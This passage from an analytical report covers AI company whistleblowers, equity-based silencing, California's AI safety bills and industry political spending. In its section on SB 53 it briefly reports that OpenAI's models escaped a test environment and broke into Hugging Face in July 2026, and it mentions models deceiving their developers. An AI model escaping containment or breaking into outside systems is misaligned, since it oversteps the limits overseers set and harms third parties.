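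The gap is so large because staying silent keeps his shares from being cancelled but does little to prevent a fall in their price. If a colleague's testimony gets the law passed, every shareholder's stake loses a tenth of its value, including the stakes of those who kept quiet, whereas only the person who speaks forfeits shares. Forfeiture is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, like a union's fine on members who work during a strike, except that it punishes people who contribute to the shared goal.

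Such a threat has almost no downside for a company as long as nobody tests it. If it silences everyone, the company never has to carry it out, so Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity is poor evidence that the clause did no harm. The ban on mentioning the promise made matters worse, because a regulator who heard no complaints from former employees could not tell whether they were content or had signed the promise.

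Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence of conviction. He expected to lose most of what his family owned, and his later good luck does not weaken that evidence. He has since become well known, and his forecasts of AI progress attract wide attention, but he could hardly have counted on that in April 2024. He told the *New York Times* that he saw a 70 per cent chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. Someone who believes that might give up $1.7 million for even a tiny chance of reducing the risk.

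Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some former employees had signed agreements not to disparage the company. He said that Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested shares and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Offering departing employees extra money for silence is less coercive than threatening to take what they have already earned, though someone who considered only the money would see no difference between refusing $100,000 and losing $100,000.

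### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo among them, and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies know much about the risks of their systems that outsiders do not, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and have only weak duties to share what they know. They asked the companies to:

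- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using vested financial benefits to punish it
- create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff raise them openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

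The fourth request is the most contentious. An employee would decide for herself that the other channels had failed, and she might be wrong or might reveal security details that help a thief. But without it, a company could suppress a warning by accepting it and doing nothing. OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline run by the employer helps with the second request but does not put an employee in touch with a regulator.

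Signatories tended to withhold their names when they had more to lose by speaking out. All four people then working at OpenAI signed anonymously. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was still listed as an employee of an AI developer. The anonymous signatories got no public credit, so a wish for a wider reputation does not explain well why they signed.

They had some reason to be careful. OpenAI had dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that April, and he said this was partly because of a memo he had sent to directors about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal, and he acknowledged that the company's stated reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers. Even if OpenAI's account is right, colleagues who heard only about the memo and the dismissal would have raised their estimates of c.

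### Leaving before any shares vest

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his accusation that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

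Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been there for four months and that employees' shares begin to vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Neither he nor Anthropic has said how much the shares were worth. Suppose the company had promised him $4 million of shares over four years, in equal instalments every six months. He would have had to work for most of that, so calling the full $4 million a sacrifice would be misleading. But he could have stayed two more months, collected the first $500,000, and then published the same seven posts. The simplest explanation for his leaving in September is that he thought the delay mattered or no longer wanted to do the work.

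Coxon lost his shares by leaving, and would have lost them even if he had left quietly. Giving them up is therefore good evidence that he did not want to help build these systems, but not of how much he would give up to warn the public. Few AI companies will be keen to hire him after he spoke out, though *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. Leaving without shares made his warning more credible, as he pointed out himself.

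Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, but he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic and wanted the whole industry to slow down, which would probably reduce the value of his remaining shares. Attacking only Anthropic would have looked suspicious, because OpenAI competes with it. If his OpenAI holding is large, another $500,000 may have meant little to him, whereas Kokotajlo had risked most of his family's wealth. Coxon also criticised OpenAI by name while owning part of it, which could have been very expensive under OpenAI's old exit terms.

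Fame is a less convincing motive. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI drew. Leike had led one of OpenAI's main safety teams, so a junior researcher had no reason to expect a larger audience than his. Some people suspected an orchestrated campaign, a possibility Alberto mentions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* without offering evidence.

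Coxon also differed from most whistleblowers because he exposed no hidden wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared pressure to race would eventually force companies to "cut corners", and he thought fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing on. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* interview, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and found its efforts sincere. He concluded that no company could develop human-level AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

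That history fits Hirschman's account of exit and voice. Coxon first left a company he trusted less for one he trusted more. He then decided that the problem was competition between them, which neither another developer nor his managers could solve. So he left the industry and addressed the people still in it. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he ended by asking them whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system when nobody properly understood how it thought.

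Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, though it had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The first detailed response came from Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team and was posting on his own account. Stanciuc quotes him: "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance of this above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

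Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on the same subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit, and that companies must now improve their models more slowly. paddo also quotes him as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Hubinger's post shows that a serving employee of Anthropic can describe the danger very bluntly. If he owns shares, as senior staff usually do, they did not stop him. But his chief executive had been giving similar warnings for years, so he probably ran little risk of being fired for the post. Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working on the technology. Shares could influence an employee's view on whether to stay more than her view of the danger, because she keeps vesting if she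 stays. An honest belief that a careful company does more good by staying in the race could also influence that decision. Two people are far too few to separate these explanations, but the comparison suggests that researchers should study whether equity affects what employees think their company should do, as well as whether they mention the risk.

### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers in other industries because AI has produced too few to study statistically. They selected 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, including intelligence and energy. For each case, they used interviews, news reports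 and academic work to record 58 items of information, including the person's likely motives.

| Present in the case | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | at least 87% |
| Grudge | at least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Hope of gaining social status | at least 3% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Fear of losing social status | 47–77% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

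The ranges are wide because the sources often did not show whether a factor was present. Many people had several motives, and only 7 to 37 per cent seem to have acted for moral reasons alone.

Whistleblowers have reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing different people's accounts and looking at the incentives of colleagues who stayed silent. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could claim 15 to 25 per cent of the money the government recovered. Even those whistleblowers most often named integrity, justice and altruism as their reasons, though the study relied on self-reports.

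The sample has a more basic limitation, which Beri and Baker acknowledge: it includes only people who spoke up, succeeded and became well known. Suppose 1,000 employees discover wrongdoing, and 300 of them have strong moral feelings about it. If 10 per cent of those 300 report it and 1 per cent of the other 700 do, there would be 37 whistleblowers. Of these, 81 per cent would be morally motivated, compared with 30 per cent of all the employees who knew. So even if most whistleblowers have moral motives, most people may still need some other reason to come forward.

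In the data, ties to colleagues mainly discourage people from speaking out. Only one whistleblower clearly hoped to gain social status, while about half or more feared losing it. Beri and Baker expect this fear to be a serious obstacle in AI, where people know one another well and often socialise together. But in the part of the field that worries most about catastrophe, someone who speaks out may gain friends.

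The fears were reasonable, since between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. For 20 to 30 per cent this included unjust dismissal, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent ended up reporting it to an outsider. A company that wants to keep such matters internal therefore has a strong reason to deal with the first complaint properly.

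Beri and Baker recommend an office that would receive reports of violations across the AI industry, protect the people who make the reports and pay for useful ones. Few people in their sample had a financial motive, partly because only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, because staff may be giving up very lucrative careers. They would keep the reward below the full penalty so that an employee and her company couldn't arrange a violation, pay the fine and split the profit.

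A reward set as a percentage of the fine is worth little if the fine is small. Thirty per cent of the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53 would be $300,000, less than a fifth of the $1.7 million Kokotajlo stood to lose. To match his loss, the fine would have to be about $5.7 million, even if the report were certain to succeed. Rewards might also weaken the moral motive by making a whistleblower feel, or look, like a bounty hunter. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting and judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh the risk.

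Anonymity would reduce c without any payment. Only four of the 30 sought it, but famous cases over-represent people who gave their names. Two of those four later lost it. Anonymity may be hard to keep in AI too, because if six people saw a test result, their manager has only six people to suspect. Legal protection therefore has to cover people whose employer works out who they are. An office that receives reports also needs enough staff to read them. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Doubt that anyone would act was among the most common deterrents in the sample.

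### Dangers that break no law

All these proposals work best when a company has broken a law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Suppose an engineer finds that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and her company decides to release it anyway. If no statute forbids the release, she has no violation to report, no penalty to share in and often no protection if the company dismisses her. The Right to Warn letter makes this one of its main arguments.

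American law protects some people who report lawful dangers, but mostly those who work for the government.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees who report violations of law | No |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies who report fraud | No |
| Dodd–Frank Act | People who report securities violations to the SEC | No |
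| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most civilian federal employees | Yes, if it is substantial and specific |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Yes, if it is substantial and specific |

Financial law can sometimes help indirectly. A company that tells investors it tests every model, and then skips the tests, may be committing fraud even if no law requires the tests. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before speaking to regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures. But an engineer who is worried about pathogens should not have to present that concern as a securities complaint.

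Staff who speak out also risk being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers to have taken that risk. Wylie's disclosures about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that harvested the data of some 50 million Facebook users, led to several federal inquiries.

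Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a version in the House. The bill would protect someone who reports a violation of federal law, a security flaw that could let others steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to court if the department took too long to decide. She could win back her job and twice her lost pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights.

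Neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025, and in September 2026 the Senate majority leader was still describing AI legislation as something for the future. States have moved faster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state that clear whistleblower protections could reveal more than developers disclose on their own, and California's SB 53 now protects some staff who report catastrophic dangers.

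The federal bill would have helped the engineer with the pathogen result, but probably not Coxon. It covers reports to officials, Congress and managers, but not posts on X, and his warning was about the direction of a whole industry rather than a specific danger his company had ignored. Those limits are reasonable because companies could hardly dismiss anyone if every general disagreement about strategy counted as protected whistleblowing, and because a public post can reveal dangerous details that a confidential report would not. The bill also offers no rewards and would not restore shares that an employee forfeits by resigning before they vest. A developer could itself remove part of the financial pressure by paying its risk evaluators in cash instead of shares.

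## Company positions on California's AI safety bills

Several AI safety bills reached California Governor Gavin Newsom between 2024 and 2026. He vetoed Senate Bill (SB) 1047 in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which protects some staff who report catastrophic dangers. In September 2026, he signed SB 813 and Assembly Bill (AB) 1405 together. The same few companies took positions on most of these four bills, so we can follow how each company responded as the proposed duties and its own circumstances changed.

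### SB 1047 and its opponents

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later summarised the duties it would have placed on developers. Before training, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance. If a model caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, the state could have fined the developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

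In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. It argued that weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter, that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was largely right, because OpenAI's argument applied to any state law on catastrophic risk, whatever it required. In the same letter, OpenAI supported three federal bills, on a government safety institute, research computing and education. None of them, as OpenAI described them, would have restricted what it could release.

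Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and ThePrint reports that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, campaigned against the bill, arguing that it would hurt small companies and freely available models. Few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model, but many build on models that Meta gives away. If Meta had stopped releasing them for fear of liability, investors in those start-ups could have lost money even if the bill didn't apply to any company they had funded.

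Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI, which had not yet published a safety framework. Newsom vetoed it, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

### Anthropic's amendments

In a letter to an Assembly committee on 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. If they made only some of the changes, it might or might not support the bill.

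Its main objection was to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". The bill would have let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted developers to publish a safety protocol but decide for themselves what went into it. The state could punish a company that had no protocol, failed to follow it or lied about it, and could step in if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic also asked legislators to:

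- drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state agency
- delete a duty on cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought large amounts of computing power
- limit whistleblower protection to reports about a company's safety protocol, and exclude contractors
- give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident
- remove mentions of criminal penalties

The company's reasons were mostly practical. Its leaders had spent months writing its own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Officials who had never built an AI model of this kind might therefore require the wrong tests. A 72-hour deadline could distract the people dealing with an incident, and the clause on contractors seemed to cover even food vendors.

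Liability after a catastrophe can give a company too little reason to prevent one, though, because the company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $200 million. A precaution that costs $500 million and removes the risk would be worth it for the public but not for the company. Anthropic's proposal let the state act early against imminent catastrophes, but an inadequate safety protocol can be dangerous long before a catastrophe is imminent.

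The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Six days later, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. It described the new text as halfway between the original and its own proposal. The amendments removed the agency and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before any harm, but kept the duty on cloud companies and the short reporting deadline.

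### The charge that Anthropic weakened the bill

Critics in the AI safety community say that Anthropic weakened a bill it claimed to favour and then failed to support it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called Anthropic's July proposals "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". He objected that they touched on the work of several committees, giving each a chance to kill the bill. Other critics point out that Anthropic's letter to Newsom never used the word "support" for its own position, so the company could tell investors that it had not endorsed the bill while telling people worried about safety that it had thought well of it.

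Critics are right that Anthropic weakened the bill. It asked for less state power over developers and got some of what it wanted. It is less clear whether the company acted in bad faith. It had said in advance that partial changes might not win its support, so it broke no promise by withholding a full endorsement. Several of the clauses it opposed survived, so some critics seem to overstate its success when they claim that legislators met nearly all its requests. Anthropic also helped the bill somewhat by telling the governor in its letter that the burden was "feasible" for companies like itself, which undercut other companies' warnings.

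The request about cloud companies looks more suspicious. Anthropic did not sell cloud computing, so the clause would have affected it little directly. But Amazon and Google did, and both were investors in Anthropic and supplied its computing power. Anthropic's stated reason was that the clause duplicated federal requirements. If so, deleting the clause would have done little harm to safety, but Anthropic would also have lost little if it had stayed in the bill.

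### What legislators removed from SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, based largely on their report. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations must report serious safety incidents to the state.

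The committee's analysis lists many concessions to opponents. Legislators:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections
- made assessments of models used only inside a company confidential
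- narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm

The change to the incident rules mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. The break-in injured nobody, so that clause did not require a report, though a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might have.

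In the academics' report, Bommasani and colleagues had named outside evaluation as a key way to increase transparency, but SB 53 only requires large developers to say how they use outside evaluators.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after legislators published the weaker text. The company said the bill would formalise what it and several other developers already did, and would remove the temptation for companies to disclose less in order to compete. SB 53 also resembles the bill Anthropic had asked for in 2024, which helps explain the endorsement. The bill lets companies choose what their frameworks contain, gives them 15 days to report most incidents, excludes contractors and creates no new regulator.

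SB 53 left out the liability clause that Anthropic had proposed. In its August 2024 letter, the company had warned that transparency alone would let companies announce very weak precautions and face only public disapproval. SB 53 goes somewhat further, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a company can still write a weak framework and follow it. Anthropic was therefore backing a law that fell short of its earlier standard. It may have thought the alternative was no law at all, a reasonable fear a year after the veto.

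OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state law if it signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to federal testing, so under this proposal it could have met California's requirements without doing anything new. The final law lets the state accept federal rules in place of its own reporting duties only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

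Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 differ. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) says that neither OpenAI nor Meta publicly opposed the bill, but *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that OpenAI lobbied against it. Both could be true if OpenAI lobbied mainly in private. Companies can also leave public opposition to trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, and three other business groups demanded further changes.

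### SB 813 and AB 1405

SB 813 creates a voluntary system for independent assessment of AI models. Senator Jerry McNerney's office writes in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the state will set requirements for "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors with rules on their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

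SB 813 and AB 1405 matter because they make compulsory audits of AI systems more feasible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) found that legislators had repeatedly proposed such audits but never enacted them. Trade associations had objected that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards or way to discipline bad auditors. The two bills begin to provide both, so that objection will be harder to make again. Trade associations also opposed SB 813. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the seven-member commission proposed in an earlier version could not possibly have the expertise to set standards for every industry.

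Anthropic endorsed both bills in August 2026 and OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September, hours before Newsom signed, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. OpenAI's endorsement could hardly have affected the outcome unless the company had privately told the governor of its support earlier, but it did let the company share the credit. Anthropic's endorsement was riskier because opponents had more time to respond.

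Lehane (2026) explained OpenAI's decision in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that the company had not endorsed some of these bills in the past but had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. He still preferred federal requirements and saw state laws as a basis for them. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", which overstates its support for the bill in 2025.

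Anthropic's position had changed too. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. He compared this to aircraft regulation. Both companies also supported an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. This is better evidence that they changed their minds than their support for California's voluntary system, because the Illinois audits would be mandatory.

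| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, 2024 | Signed, 2025 | Signed, 2026 |
| Liability | Fines of 10 to 30 per cent of computing cost; lawsuits possible before harm | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | None for developers that decline an assessment |
| Audits | Compulsory | None; developers say how they use outsiders | Voluntary, with standards and a register |
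| Disclosure | Redacted safety protocols and incident reports | Frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | Rules on auditors' independence and transparency |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave qualified approval | Endorsed | Endorsed in August |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought a substitute; reportedly lobbied against | Endorsed on the day of signing |
| Google and Meta | Raised concerns | Meta did not publicly oppose | Not among the named backers |

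### Testing three explanations

Companies may support AI safety rules because they already do what the rules require, because the rules burden their rivals more, or because their stated mission requires such rules. Each reason would lead Anthropic to support a duty to publish a safety framework, since it already had one, some rivals did not, and its mission is to develop AI safely. Its support for that duty therefore does little to show which reason applies, and positions on other clauses are better evidence.

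| Clause | If firms support what they already do | If firms want to burden rivals | If firms follow a safety mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| State judges precautions before harm | Fight | Accept if rivals are less prepared | Accept |
| Compulsory outside audits | Fight until they have them | Accept | Accept |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Indifferent | Accept if rivals own the clouds | Accept |
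| Exemption for small developers | Indifferent | Fight | Accept if small developers pose little danger |
| Broad whistleblower protection | Fight | Indifferent | Accept |

The "raising rivals' costs" explanation fits poorly with the companies' positions on exemptions. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 20 per cent of revenue for a company at SB 53's original threshold of $100 million, but 4 per cent for one at the final threshold of $500 million. A large developer that wanted to harm small competitors should therefore have fought to keep the lower threshold. Yet OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt small developers, and Anthropic wanted officials to be able to raise SB 1047's threshold. Anthropic also asked for the duty on cloud companies to be deleted, even though it would have fallen on Google, one of its main competitors.

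This evidence is limited because small start-ups pose little threat to OpenAI. OpenAI gives up little by asking to exempt them, and the request makes it look fair. Its main rivals are other large developers. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to improve security and to monitor their models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, especially if they came to cover smaller ones. He also said the protections might be necessary.

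OpenAI had already spent heavily on this kind of monitoring and said that doing so had delayed its research. A law that made an equally large rival do the same would raise the rival's costs only to the level OpenAI already bears. Any company that wanted to be careful without falling behind its competitors would want the same law, as in the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test. The sinister version of the explanation holds only if the rule costs rivals more than it costs its sponsor. OpenAI's proposal might have that effect on a company with revenue just above $500 million, but Lehane has said that the strictest rules should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories.

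The idea that companies support requirements they already meet fits more of the evidence. It explains why Anthropic resisted outside judgement of its precautions in 2024 and later endorsed SB 53, and why OpenAI wanted its existing agreements to count as compliance. But OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks in 2024, and neither backed SB 1047. According to *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the bill would have required AI laboratories to do safety evaluations they had already promised. It also would have added a penalty and had someone outside the company decide whether the evaluations were good enough. So companies seem willing to accept a legal duty to do what they already do, as long as they control how they do it.

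Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on SB 1047 even though in 2024 both were San Francisco companies with similar products and safety frameworks, and the bill would have imposed much the same duties on each. Anthropic's stated mission could explain why it was more favourable, as could the views of its staff, many of whom had joined because of that mission. Critics claim, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic's leaders at first opposed state regulation and softened after employees objected. If that is true, employees' beliefs influenced the company as they had at Google in 2018, because managers needed to keep their staff.

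Anthropic's position on whistleblowers is the hardest to explain as a result of its safety mission. A company that puts safety first should want its employees to be able to report a wide range of dangers, but Anthropic tried to limit what they could report. Its reason was that a vague clause could protect people who leak trade secrets over unrelated grievances. But a company can present nearly any objection to a safety rule as concern for better safety rules, so what it predicted before its circumstances changed is better evidence of its motives. In August 2024 Anthropic wrote that more prescriptive regulation might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had learned what worked. Less than two years later, Amodei called for such regulation. That makes it less likely that the 2024 argument was only an excuse for delay. By 2026, though, Anthropic was also much larger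 and could comply with strict rules far more easily.

### Staff who supported SB 1047

On 9 September 2024, while Newsom was considering SB 1047, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged him to sign it. Writing in a personal capacity, they argued that powerful models might soon make biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure easier, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers and guard against them.

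The 100 signers faced different risks, so some needed courage to sign and others needed almost none. An employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta was contradicting her employer, and might reasonably have worried about promotion or her standing with managers. An Anthropic employee went only a little further than her chief executive had, and an xAI employee was agreeing with Musk. Former employees could not be fired, though some still owned shares.

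Signing was also less risky than it would have been a few months earlier, because by September OpenAI had promised not to cancel former employees' vested equity. A manager who wanted to punish one signatory would also have had to explain why he was ignoring the others. Even so, a small chance of losing a promotion probably mattered more to a signatory than the bill's effect on her shares, because her one signature was very unlikely to decide whether Newsom signed.

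Signatories who contradicted their employers had no obvious financial motive. They more likely acted out of belief, though approval from friends who worried about AI may also have helped. They had less bargaining power than the Google employees who signed the Maven letter, because Newsom did not depend on their work and nobody threatened to resign. They could offer him only their expertise and their names, and he vetoed the bill.

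The letter weakens some of the companies' arguments. OpenAI had warned that the bill would drive engineers out of California, but some of those engineers were asking for it. Many signatories also knew from their own work how hard safety testing was, and did not think the bill's requirements were impossible to meet. But they were a small minority of the companies' employees, and most of their colleagues said nothing either way. Engineers can also judge whether a test is feasible better than they can judge whether a state attorney general would enforce the law sensibly, which was one of Anthropic's main doubts.

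Former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his equity that spring, and William Saunders wrote to California's leaders in August 2024, soon after OpenAI announced its opposition to the state's bill. They said that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation but opposed it now that a bill was under consideration. Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, so even if Altman had been asking for federal regulation, defeating California's bill would leave OpenAI with no such law for the time being.

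## Company spending and lobbying on federal AI law

OpenAI has long preferred federal AI rules to state ones, and by 2026 Anthropic was also asking for a binding federal law. As of December 2026, Congress had not passed one. Meanwhile, AI companies, founders and investors had spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who would write it.

Much of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

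### Two networks on opposite sides

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants one light federal framework for AI instead of differing state laws. Its largest named donors are Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; his wife, Anna; and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm campaigned against SB 1047. One arm of the network supports Democrats and another supports Republicans. A linked non-profit can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

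Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded the opposing network, Public First, to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to resist state regulation, as Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
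| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Largest contest between them | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

The sums raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which drew on FEC records. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the $125 million as the network's own figure for the second half of 2025, and puts the amount in its main committee's filing at $50.3 million. Other parts of the network may have received the rest. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, based on a count soon after the vote on 3 November, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

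Leading the Future won 85 per cent of its contests and Public First won 59 per cent. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it spent its money better. If 38 of its 48 candidates would have won anyway, it won only three of the ten contests in which its money could have changed the result. It spent over $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state.

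A donor who supports a candidate sure to win is more likely seeking that candidate's attention when a bill comes up than trying to decide the election. This attention is especially useful to donors who want to stop a law, since either chamber can reject a bill and the president can veto it. But it doesn't guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

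The campaign against Bores instead showed other legislators what might happen to them if they wrote laws like his. He had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and he lost a Democratic primary in June 2026. But Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him, so the result doesn't show that money beat him, and the threat became less convincing as voters turned against the industry. The Intercept's analysis, relayed by HR NEWS, found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

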